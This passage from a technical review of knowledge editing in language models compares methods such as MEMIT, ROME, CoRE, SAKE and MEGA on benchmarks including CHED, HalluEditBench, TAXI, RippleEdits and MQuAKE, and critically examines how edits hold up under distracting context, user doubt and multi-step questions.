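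A narrower spread of confidence need not do harm if the model's most confident decisions are still the most accurate. To test this, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and took the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better, and multiplying every confidence by the same factor doesn't change it. The area rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits and by 0.102 after MEMIT, compared with 0.005 after the random changes. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. LoRA had pushed the model towards its own memory and MEMIT towards the passage, but both made its confidence a less reliable sign that it had chosen correctly between them.

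General damage to the model could also explain the result, so Anand tested this by making the random changes larger. Even when these changes had cut MMLU to 0.3725, the area rose by only 0.088, less than after either kind of editing. This is a good control, but the LoRA model did suffer some harm. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, tripled from 9.8 to 29.0. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on a second model, Mistral 7B, it varied more than threefold with the order of the same 1,000 edits.

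The last test used a real retriever, which returned three documents for each question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The unedited model answered 59.2% of questions correctly, the LoRA model 47.1% and the MEMIT model 45.4%. This test is harsher than ordinary use because the documents always conflict. Anand reports that the rise in the area correctly ranked five saved versions of the model by overall accuracy. It misranks these two edited models, because LoRA had a slightly larger rise, which should mean lower accuracy, but was slightly more accurate. For individual facts, the size of M after editing predicted failures moderately well with LoRA and hardly better than chance with MEMIT.

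## Tests in which context brings the old fact back

In an example from Park and colleagues, an edit changes a model's stored employer for Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon. If a user first asks who is in charge of developing the iPhone, the edited model then completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple" again. When they read the model's internal vectors at each layer as if they were the final output, "Apple" gradually emerged in the later layers. Unlike CounterFact+, the tests below concern the edited fact itself.

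### How CHED builds a distracting sentence

CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) extends CounterFact. For each edit, Park and colleagues looked up the subject, the old object and the new object in Wikidata, a public database of entities and the links between them, and collected every entity one link away. After filtering, they had 4.3 million related words for 21,782 facts. Many were too common to identify a particular fact. "English", for example, appeared 10,664 times, while "Magic Johnson" appeared once.

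Rare words were far more distracting than common ones. In a trial with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, 90.9% of edits succeeded with no text before the prompt. Success fell only to 88.0% when the prompt followed a sentence containing one of the most common words linked to the old object, but to 72.7% when the sentence contained one of the rarest. The final selection took the ten rarest words for each entity and kept the five closest to it in meaning. Picking words at random from the same lists would have been simpler and worked nearly as well. On 5,000 facts, success was 69.1% with the selected words and 71.7% with the random ones.

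GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words using each related word. The sentence had to lead smoothly into the edited prompt without naming the subject or either object, unless the related word contained one of those names. A second set of sentences names the subject, the old object or the new object.

In one example, the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and the prompt is "Michael Jordan is a professional". The tester puts one context sentence before the prompt. The sentence that names the old object describes a player who took up basketball in high school. Other sentences use a related term instead. The term for the old object is FIBA, the international basketball federation, and its sentence is "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." The term for the subject is "Magic Johnson", and the term for the new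 object is "football". The model then writes up to 50 tokens, and the edit succeeds if the output contains "soccer" and does not contain "basketball".

The main experiment tested each method on 1,000 edits. The table gives success rates, in percent, for Llama 3 8B. It includes CoRE and EMMET, which are discussed below.

| Text before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
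| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Contains a word linked to the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 | 90.5 |
| Names the old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 78.0 |
| Contains a word linked to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| Names the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

With MEMIT, a single sentence about a related topic lowered the score by 18 points, and a sentence naming the old object lowered it by 44. The results for Mistral 7B were similar, with the score falling from 86.5% to 71.0% and 50.5%, respectively.

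### What counts as a failure

These losses do not all mean that the old fact came back, because models also tend to repeat recent words, as on CounterFact+. Under CHED's rule, an edited model that repeats "basketball" from the sentence before the prompt fails, whatever it would otherwise have answered about Jordan. The unedited model's results give a rough measure of this tendency. It had not been edited to link Jordan with soccer, yet it "succeeded" on 40.1% of facts when the sentence named the new object. A sentence that names the old object presumably has about as strong an effect in the other direction, and MEMIT's loss in that condition is about the same size. The 46.4% is therefore weak evidence about what the model still stores. Sentences with related words make a better test, since most of them contain neither object.

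The ban on mentioning the old object also rules out some answers that are consistent with the edit. After an edit changed the mother tongue of the French actor Jalil Lespert, a model wrote that it was Dutch, then mentioned his good understanding of French. Park and colleagues count this as a return to the old fact, but a native speaker of Dutch can understand French. Other outputs do contradict the edit. For example, a model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, then added that the official language is Spanish.

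The longer a model writes, the more chances it has to mention the old object. In a separate comparison with a limit of 10 tokens instead of 50, MEMIT succeeded on 86.5% of prompts that followed a word linked to the old object, compared with 72.7% in the main experiment. Many of the failures therefore seem to occur after the model has begun its answer. They still matter because a reader would see both the new claim and the old one, but they are a different fault from giving the old answer immediately.

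### Random words and words from the user

The 10-token comparison also included controls. Park and colleagues replaced each related word with a random one, and in another condition replaced the whole sentence with a random sentence. They ran everything twice, once with the model simply continuing the text and once with the sentence presented as a message from the user. MEMIT's success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent, were:

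| Text before the prompt | Model continues the text | User supplies the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a word linked to the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Random word in its place | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

The gap between the related word and a random one was 11 points when the user supplied the text, but under 2 points when the model continued the text. Park and colleagues also recorded the average probability of the new object, which does not depend on what the model writes later. In the continuing condition, this was 70.6% after a related word, 70.0% after a random word and 78.0% after a random sentence. The claim that the related words cause most of the distraction therefore holds much better for conversation than for plain text.

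Under the 50-token rule, however, the related word alone did about as much harm as the full sentence (73.2% against 72.7%). A related word is evidently enough to cause the harm, though other words can cause nearly as much, at least in plain text.

Moving the text to the user's turn lowered MEMIT's score by 12.6 points when the text was related words and by 5 points when it was random sentences, so part of the drop comes from the chat format itself. Park and colleagues suggest that training on users' preferences makes a model attend more closely to what the user writes. They did not test this. One test would be to compare a chat model with the same model before that training.

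### Attention to the distracting word

To see why related words interfere, Park and colleagues measured attention from the last token before the answer to each word in the added sentence, averaged over all layers and heads. They then counted how often the related word received more attention than any other word. In the unedited Llama 3, this happened in 61.8% of sentences for words linked to the old object and 67.1% for words linked to the new object.

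They compare these figures with a chance level of 21%, because a related word makes up about 3 of the 14 tokens in a typical sentence. This baseline is too low because the score adds up the attention to all the tokens of a related word, so a three-token name would usually beat a one-token word even if attention were spread evenly. Random words in the same role are a better comparison, and they came first 40.6% of the time. Related words still attract extra attention by this comparison, but the gap is roughly 20 points instead of 40.

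The evidence that editing changes this attention is weak. After CoRE, attention to words linked to the old object fell from 61.8% to 57.8%, while attention to words linked to the new object rose from 67.1% to 68.8%. MEMIT produced almost the same pattern, at 59.1% and 68.5%, although Park and colleagues present it as distinctive of CoRE. The two methods differ only when the user supplies the text. In that case, attention to words linked to the old object went from 68.9% to 69.7% with MEMIT and to 65.9% with CoRE. These results are also correlations, and Park and colleagues ran no intervention like the one Wang and colleagues used to test attention drift.

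### The CoRE remedy and the cost of ignoring context

CoRE (Context Robust Editing) changes MEMIT's search for the new value in two ways. First, for each edit, it replaces the unrelated texts before the prompt with 15 sentences: five built around the subject, five around the old object and five around the new one. If the edit changes Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the search must find a value that makes the model answer "soccer" even after a sentence about basketball.

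A value fitted to so many different sentences could end up relying on quirks of each. After a MEMIT edit, the internal vectors for the same fact in different contexts lay further apart than before, especially in later layers. CoRE's second change is a penalty on that spread, added to the loss in the search:

(α / LD) Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors that the model produces in one layer after the i-th and j-th sentences. The sum runs over every pair of sentences and over L layers. D is the number of entries in a vector, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For N sentences, the sum of squared distances between all pairs equals N times the sum of squared distances from the average, so the formula penalizes variance. The penalty is zero when the model produces the same vectors for the fact after every sentence.

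The new sentences alone raised success after a related word from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. When the context named the old object, success rose from 46.4% to 49.8% with the new sentences and to 55.4% with the penalty added. The related-word test is fairer because CoRE prepares each edit with sentences that name the old object, much like the contexts in the harder test. Compared with each method's score without context, a related word lowered CoRE's success by 9 points, half of MEMIT's drop. Naming the old object lowered CoRE's success by 37 points, close to MEMIT's drop of 44. When the user supplied the text, CoRE succeeded on 84.9% of prompts after a related word, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT.

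CoRE and MEMIT damage nearby facts about equally. On neighbourhood prompts, which Park and colleagues also scored from the model's written output, the unedited model reached 48.1%, MEMIT 34.7% and CoRE 34.8%. CoRE also does no more harm to general ability than MEMIT does. It averaged 47.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for MEMIT and 49.9% for the unedited model.

A badly damaged model can look very robust. EMMET, a relative of MEMIT that makes every new fact in a batch hold exactly, kept 90.5% success after a related word and 78.0% after the old object's name, the best results in both conditions, but it averaged 7.4% on the general benchmarks. It scored 0.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. That is far below chance, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, lost only 7 points when the context named the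 old object, but its general average was 16.6%. EMMET also lowered attention to related words of both kinds. Context will not mislead a model that has largely stopped using it, so a robustness score means little without a test of general ability.

### Longer passages and live conversation

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, edited one fact at a time in Llama 2 7B. They then put about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the old answer removed, before a prompt about the edited fact. They counted how often the new answer appeared in the first sentence of the output and how often the old one appeared. With the added text, the new answer appeared in 55.7% of cases instead of 99.9% for edits made with ROME, and in 81.2% instead of 99.9% for MEMIT. The old answer returned in 26.3% of cases with ROME and 14.5% with MEMIT. Putting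 an unrelated article in front of the related one made little difference, so the length of the text matters less than its subject.

The passage no longer contained the old answer, so repetition cannot explain why it came back. Ma and colleagues conclude that an edit suppresses the old memory without erasing it. That is plausible, but in their example a model could also have inferred the old answer. The edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian, but the passage still mentions Tehran University Press, and a model with no memory of the dictionary could guess Persian from that. Tests using passages without such clues would show how much of the effect is recall rather than inference.

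The edits failed even more often when a pronoun replaced the subject's name in the question. With the related article before the question, the model gave the new object 39.6% of the time after a MEMIT edit and 21.3% after a ROME edit. Both methods act through the subject's name, so the edit affects a question about "it" only if the model connects the pronoun with the name earlier in the text.

Ma and colleagues also used live conversations to test 50 facts that MEMIT had edited successfully. GPT-4 played a user who asked questions related to each fact for up to five rounds without giving the answer away. Human annotators found that the edited model went back to the old answer in 38% of the conversations, often after first giving the new one. In another 22%, it rejected the new answer without returning to the old one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. The model still identified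 Dawkins as a biologist, and the conversation then led it to contradict the edit.

The annotators found invented claims in 78% of the conversations, such as that the United Kingdom borders China. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the unedited model, which could also invent claims. The 38% figure is more informative because the model had given the new answer at first. But it comes from only 50 conversations with one method, and GPT-4 was instructed to look for signs of confusion.

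Benchmark facts may also be easier to edit than the facts people ask about. Wikipedia articles about CounterFact's subjects typically get hundreds or a few thousand views a month, while articles about subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets often get tens of thousands. In tests without added context, Ma and colleagues found that success on reworded prompts was about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT for the most viewed subjects, though success on the original prompt hardly changed. If the same holds with context, the losses above would be larger for well-known facts.

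### Open doubt

Ma and colleagues wrote two further prompts in which, unlike in the tests above, a user disputes the edit. Both begin with the edited statement, for example that the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian. In the first, the user objects that this can't be right and asks for the correct answer. In the second, the user claims to be sure that the answer is Persian. The prompt then includes an apology, written for the model, in which it agrees with the user, and ends with another request for the answer.

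Over the two prompts together, Llama 2 7B kept the new answer 16.9% of the time when edited with ROME and 24.2% with MEMIT. With IKE, the in-context method, it kept the new answer only 1.3% of the time, compared with 93.2% in the previous test, which put a long related passage in front. IKE's edit is just more text in the prompt. An objection contradicts that text, while background information doesn't, and the model seems to follow whatever comes last.

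The second prompt is a severe test because it includes words, attributed to the model, that concede the point before the model has to answer. Staying consistent with those words favours the old answer. The edits in CounterFact are also deliberately false, so the user who objects is right, and a model that gives way has returned to the truth. The test measures persistence, which is useful to someone who wants an edit to stick, but a well-informed model should sometimes fail it. However, true updates are also lost under doubt. When Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with facts that changed between 2021 and 2023, ROME kept 46.3% of the new answers under doubt and IKE kept 2.1%.

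The edit is usually still in the model even when a prompt brings the old fact back. Ma and colleagues tested remedies on 1,000 CounterFact facts. In one, the ROME-edited model first stated which fact the prompt was asking for, then answered with that statement added to the prompt. This raised success under doubt from 16.9% to 75.5%, though part of the gain may come from the instructions, which included a worked example based on the first doubt prompt. The extra step also lowered success on fill-in-the-blank questions from 67.0% to 41.7%. Another remedy, close to CoRE's idea, added related passages to ROME's search for the new value. It raised success after a related passage from 55.6% to 71.8% but didn't help under doubt, where success fell slightly, to 13.5%.

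### Steering the answer from inside

Two later methods do very well on the doubt prompts. Both use activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors as the model runs, without changing its weights.

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, treat a fact as a whole family of prompts. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the edited prompt. The researchers run each one through the model to collect the final-layer vectors that lead to the old answer. They then run the paraphrases again with instructions that make the model give the new answer, and collect those vectors too. The next step is to find a map that turns the first group of vectors into the second:

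m(h) = Ah + b

SAKE chooses A and b so that the mapped vectors have the same average and covariance (how their entries vary together) as the vectors for the new answer. Among all maps that do this for normally distributed vectors, SAKE uses the one that moves them least, which has an exact formula. When Scialanga and colleagues matched only the averages, success on paraphrases with Llama 2 7B fell from 82.0% with the full map to 40.7%.

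For each new prompt, SAKE measures the distance between the prompt's embedding (a vector that summarises its meaning) and the average embedding of the paraphrases. If the distance is below a threshold, the map replaces the final vector and the model writes its answer from the replacement; otherwise, SAKE leaves the vector unchanged.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, chose where to steer by studying edits made with other methods. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs changed the log-probability of an answer in the edited and unedited models. In successful edits, the increase for the new object came mostly from attention in middle and late layers, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old object. Their method, MEGA, therefore applies SAKE's kind of map across those layers (15 to 40 in GPT-2 XL and 13 to 31 in Llama 2 7B) instead of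 only at the end.

They tested 120 CounterFact edits, one at a time. The percentages of new answers kept under the two doubt prompts were:

| | GPT-2 XL, first prompt | GPT-2 XL, second prompt | Llama 2 7B, first prompt | Llama 2 7B, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| SAKE | 99 | 99 | 92 | 96 |
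| MEGA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The figures for the weaker methods vary between studies. Scialanga and colleagues, using 150 edits, got 23% for ROME on the second prompt with Llama 2 7B, whereas Cao and colleagues got 41%. The gap between steering and every other method is far too wide for this variation to matter.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. SAKE acts on the last layer, after every other layer has processed the user's objection, and replaces the result. ActAdd, a simpler method that only adds a fixed vector to the activations, kept 83% and 98% of new answers on Llama 2 7B with the same threshold in place. Steering seems to pass because it overrides the outcome whenever the prompt looks like the edited one. The doubt prompts are easy to recognise because they repeat the edited prompt almost word for word. If a user raised the same doubt in other words, several turns after the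 original question, the prompt might well fall outside the threshold, but neither group tested that.

Another flaw in the first doubt prompt is that it contains the new answer, and Scialanga and colleagues note that its repetitive wording often leads models to repeat their input. Cao and colleagues tested a weaker version of MEGA that steered only attention outputs in the first 26 layers of GPT-2 XL. The model gave the new answer to 16% of ordinary prompts, yet it passed the first doubt prompt every time. Steering at layer 0, which barely changed the model, scored about 7% on the doubt prompt, so copying alone doesn't explain the perfect score. But steering too weak to establish the edit can be enough when the prompt already contains the new answer. The 26-layer version also scored 47% on the second doubt prompt. A high score on either doubt prompt therefore shows that an edit has taken hold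 only if the edit also succeeds on ordinary prompts. The full versions of SAKE and MEGA meet that condition, with at least 98% success on the ordinary prompt.

MEGA's clearest gain over SAKE is on paraphrases, where success rose from 85% to 93% on GPT-2 XL and from 83% to 91% on Llama 2 7B. But on a second set of edits, about well-known subjects, MEGA left only 33% of other facts about the edited subject unchanged on Llama 2 7B, compared with 53% for ROME.

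### Ten rounds of challenge

A real user may object more than once, even to a true answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from models' real mistakes. They turned Wikidata facts on 26 topics into questions. For each model, they kept the questions it answered wrongly and used about 2,000 of them as edits. Every edit is therefore a correction, and each model scores zero on these questions before editing.

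For example, Llama 3 8B originally named the wrong hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit corrects this to El Cerro del Aripo. After the edited model answers the original question, the tester tells it that its answer was wrong and asks for a yes or no on whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point. The tester repeats this for up to ten rounds. Each round's score is the share of facts for which the model replies "Yes".

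The base model mattered as much as the editing method. On Llama 2 7B, every method's scores fell sharply over the ten rounds, but on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed high and almost level. In-context editing and the memory-based GRACE had done best at correcting the original mistakes, but their edits held up poorly when challenged. Both methods leave the model's original weights unchanged, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because LoRA, which trains added weights, also did badly.

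Ma and colleagues' results are some further evidence that the base model affects how well edits survive. Under their doubt prompts, ROME kept 44.8% of new answers on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, compared with 16.9% on the 7-billion-weight version. None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion weights, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's much stronger models would respond.

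The difference between base models may also have little to do with the edited facts. In HalluEditBench's challenge, the question contains the corrected answer, so the right reply is "Yes" in every round. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes would pass all ten rounds even if it hadn't kept the correction, and a model that gives in to criticism would fail even if it had kept it. Huang and colleagues already use a question whose right answer is "No" in their test of rewordings, which asks whether the wrong hill is the highest point. Asking both kinds of question in each round would distinguish a model that has kept the fact from one that merely says yes.

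## Tests of what follows from an edit, from categories to chains of facts

The tests so far check an edited model's answers about the changed fact or about facts that should stay the same. But an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should also change the answers to questions that depend on the museum's location. Among benchmarks that test such consequences, TAXI tests which properties a thing gains and which it keeps when an edit moves it to a new category, while RippleEdits and MQuAKE test family relations, aliases and chains of facts.

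### Moving a subject to a new category

Powell and colleagues wrote TAXI (short for taxonomic inference) by hand. It has 976 edits, each assigning a subject to a wrong category. There are 41 categories, with 183 properties between them. Each category has two common subjects and two rare ones, for a total of 164. The categories form six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments). Edits stay within a group, so a cobra can become a dog but not a trumpet. Each edit names only the subject and its new category, and properties appear only in the test.

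Write p(c) for the properties of the old category and p(c′) for those of the new one. The two main scores are the share of correct answers on these sets:

- Consistency covers p(c′) \ p(c), the properties that the new category has and the old one lacks. These should change.
- Invariance covers p(c′) ∩ p(c), the properties that both categories have. These should stay the same.

One of the edits is "A Siamese is a kind of dog". In the benchmark's table of animal properties, cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, walk, come in litters, and live with people as domesticated pets. Those properties count towards invariance because a Siamese should still have them after the edit. Barking, fetching and having puppies are listed only for dogs, so they count towards consistency. One consistency question is "A sound a Siamese makes is", with the options "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". The edited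 model passes if it gives "bark" the highest probability.

The same table shows how much the test depends on which properties are listed for each category. It lists "is a mammal" for dogs but not for cats, so by the definition this property should change, although cats are mammals too. It lists claws only for cats. Neither score covers properties that only the old category has, which avoids an error here, since real dogs also have claws.

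Powell and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B in three ways and gave 19 people a sample of the questions they gave the model. Edit success in the table means efficacy, scored by multiple choice.

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

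After fine-tuning, the model nearly always said that the Siamese was a dog, yet it chose the dog's properties no more often than chance, about 0.25. The unedited model's consistency was lower, at 0.14, because the wrong options usually include the subject's real property, which it picked. An edit that only weakened the old answer, leaving the model to guess, would therefore raise consistency to about 0.25, at least as high as fine-tuning did.

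ROME did much better, and its score understates the effect of successful edits because it includes the 22% of cases in which the edited model didn't choose the new category. If consistency stayed at 0.14 in those cases, it was about 0.51 in the rest, slightly above the score for in-context editing. A category stored by ROME may therefore affect a subject's properties about as much as one stated in the prompt.

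In-context editing also raised invariance well above the unedited model's level, so the score measures more than preservation. A prompt stating that a Pekingese is a cat may help the model pick "has fur" when it had stored little information about the breed.

Rare subjects were slightly easier to edit than common ones, with a consistency of 0.45 against 0.40 under ROME. Both methods that change weights did poorly on reversed questions, such as "One type of cow is a", with edit success of 0.10 for ROME and 0.05 for fine-tuning. In-context editing scored 1.00 on every reversed measure, probably because the model could copy the subject's name from the prompt.

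The human score shows that most people agree on the answers, but it is a less certain guide to how far models fall short. The instructions told participants that a thing inherits the properties of its category, and gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. The model's prompt only asked it to imagine the new category. This difference may explain some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.86. The benchmark also covers only everyday objects, and picking an option is easier than producing an answer unaided. Llama 2 7B is now an old and weak model, so its scores are little guide to how current models would do.

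### How language models infer properties from categories

People don't assume, as TAXI does, that every member of a category inherits its properties equally. In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed an influential account of category-based induction, the inference that one kind of thing has a property because another kind does. In their model, such an inference seems strong when the two kinds are similar, and also when the known cases are a good sample of a wider category that includes both them and the new case. For example, learning that lions and mice share a property is better evidence about mammals in general than learning that lions and tigers share it. Steven Sloman later found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that penguins are birds.

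Rodriguez and colleagues designed their questions about invented properties to separate similarity from membership. They paired each category with its members and with an equal number of non-members, half of them very similar to the category and half very different. For example, a bee is more similar to the category of birds than a penguin is, according to a measure fitted to human judgements. On average, the four models favoured "Yes" for members, whether similar to the category or not, and seldom did so for non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which also tended to answer "Yes" for similar non-members.

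Similarity still made a difference among both members and non-members. Across all pairs, its correlation with the probability of "Yes" was 0.59 to 0.68 using the measure based on human judgements, and 0.26 to 0.42 using one based on word senses. These correlations partly reflect membership, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. But the models also favoured similar members over dissimilar ones, which membership can't explain.

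They then looked inside the models for the judgement that one thing is a kind of another, using a method called distributed alignment search. It works by swapping part of one computation into another:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer is no, such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are.
2. Run it on a question whose answer is yes, with robins in place of orchids.
3. Copy part of the internal vector, at one layer and one token, from the second run into the first.
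4. Check whether the answer changes to yes.

The method trains on 3,000 examples to find which directions in the vector to copy. The best place to copy from was usually the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swapping there gave the answer that membership predicts in 80 to 90% of new cases. When the test kept only dissimilar members and similar non-members, the figure fell to 63 to 67% with the human-based measure and 81 to 85% with the other. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations mix membership with similarity. Part of the drop repeats the behavioural result, because if a model already answers "yes" for bees, copying that judgement can't produce the "no" that membership predicts.

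These findings suggest testing whether similarity matters. If it does, a Siamese edited to be a dog should take on a dog's properties more readily than a cobra edited the same way. TAXI includes both edits, but Powell and colleagues compare results only by group and by how common the subject is. The latter comparison can't isolate similarity, because common and rare breeds differ in how much text describes them as well as in how well they fit the category.

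TAXI adds a result that the invented properties could not provide. After a ROME edit, the new category is only in the weights, yet the model chose the new properties about three times as often as before. It may have inferred them from the category, the same process by which a model might recover a removed fact, or the edit may have strengthened word associations. ROME makes the vector for "Siamese" strongly favour "dog", which may also make words that often accompany "dog", such as "bark", more likely. Editing the Louvre's location to Rome raised the score of "Vatican" in much the same way. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish inference from association.

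### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits. It uses facts from Wikidata: 2,000 recent ones, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then checks six things:

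- Logical generalization: Prince is now also a sibling of Nicholas.
- Composition through the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- Composition through another subject: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has the new sibling too.
- Subject aliasing: so does Prince Rogers Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
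- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is the same as before.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. A low score therefore can't result from a failed edit or from missing knowledge of the other facts, as it can in TAXI.

For popular subjects, LLaMA 7B edited with ROME answered 22.0% of the logical generalization questions correctly, 37.4% of those on composition through the new object, and 16.2% of those on composition through another subject. In-context editing, which puts the edit in the prompt instead, scored 57.2%, 85.1% and 67.6% on the same tests. Perfect scores for aliases and preservation raised ROME's overall average to 49.4%, despite its weak results on the other tests. ROME scored only 20.6% on relation specificity, compared with 78.0% for in-context editing, so its edits usually spoiled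 other facts about the same person.

ROME scores low on composition through another subject, probably because its edits depend on the prompt containing the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so its wording doesn't trigger the edit.

When edited models failed, they usually did not give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits and found that 20.5% named the original object. Another 45% avoided the question, for example by answering "unknown", and the rest gave new wrong answers. With in-context editing, 71% of the failures were abstentions. In the tests with distracting context, by contrast, models often reverted to the old fact. Some of the abstentions may be sensible, because a model told to imagine that Prince had another sibling has little reason to be sure about the rest of his family.

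### Chains of two, three and four facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits with questions that follow longer chains of facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. For example, Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E* and works for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the edited model should answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

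The test includes only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. Before editing, the model correctly answered 40.5% of a 3,000-question sample. After editing with MEMIT, it could state 96.2% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. On those questions, ROME scored 7.4% and fine-tuning scored 1.5%. The scoring was generous, because each question had three wordings and a correct answer to any one of them was enough.

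The fall from 40.5% probably overstates the damage from editing. For a real chain, the training data may include texts that mention *WALL-E*, Pixar and Emeryville together, so the model could answer without combining separate facts. No text connects *WALL-E* with Beijing, so the edited model has to combine the facts at every step. Even so, 7% is very low for a model that can state nearly all of the new facts.

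GPT-J did somewhat better when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step answers. ROME's score rose to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. This fits the explanation above, because once the model writes "University of Glasgow", the name that triggers the edit is in the text. On a second set of 1,868 questions about real changes, such as new heads of state, ROME's score rose from 0.3% to 11.3%.

Zhong and colleagues also propose MeLLo, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a searchable list. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each from memory. It then looks up the closest entry in the list and replaces its answer if the two conflict. MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J and 52.1% with the larger GPT-3.5. When the list held the edits for all 3,000 questions, the scores fell to 14.2% and 30.9%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection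 for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that once a system like MeLLo inserts a changed answer, the model may stop partway through its reasoning or reason along a different path.

### Editing the whole neighbourhood at once

Another approach is to work out an edit's consequences first and write them into the model along with it. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how existing editors treat nearby facts. They sorted the facts around each RippleEdits edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the first group changed correctly, and 64.7% of the second group were right before the edit and wrong afterwards. With AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect old facts algebraically, 71.2% of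 the second group went from right to wrong. GLAME did best at changing the first group and did the least damage to the second, so the two aims need not conflict.

Their own method, joint neighbourhood optimization, plans a new value for the edited fact and for every fact that should change with it. It chooses the values vᵢ that minimise

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

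As in MEMIT, kᵢ is the key of a fact and W is the weight matrix. The first term pushes each value to make the model output the new object oᵢ. The second term limits how far each value moves from its current one. Its weight dᵢ is the greatest similarity between kᵢ and the key of any fact that should stay, so values move less when their keys are close to a protected key. In the third term, sᵢⱼ is large when two keys are close together, which keeps their values close too. This helps because one matrix must produce all the values, and mapping nearly identical keys to very different values would require a large change to it. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

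Before changing the weights, the method checks whether the planned values would produce the right answers, and it rejects the edit if too many would be wrong. It applies accepted edits using AlphaEdit's projection. On 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, logical generalization reached 72.1%, against 63.1% for the best of the other methods, and relation specificity reached 72.4%, against 58.7%. Success on the edits themselves was 96.2%, about three points below the best. The check rejected only 3.7% of edits, but without it logical generalization and relation specificity both fell by almost six points. Because the method applied edits in sequence, rejecting a few bad ones must have prevented damage to many of the others.

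The method uses a language model guided by logical rules to generate facts related to an edit, then writes those facts into the edited model too. When a test question covers one of them, the score measures ordinary efficacy, meaning whether the model recalls a fact that was written in. The high scores therefore don't show that a model infers the consequences of an edit. Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same extra facts, so the comparison is fair. The method also depends on the generated facts being correct. In an audit of 200 RippleEdits edits, 92.5% of the sets of related facts had no errors among the facts checked.

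### Models that write out their reasoning

Step-by-step answers helped GPT-J use its edits, but they can hinder a model trained to reason at length. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B and asked it for the new facts with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used counterfactual edits from MQuAKE and a new set, FictBio, which gives companies and governments plausible but invented leaders. The table gives the percentage of new facts that the model stated correctly when asked in the original wording.

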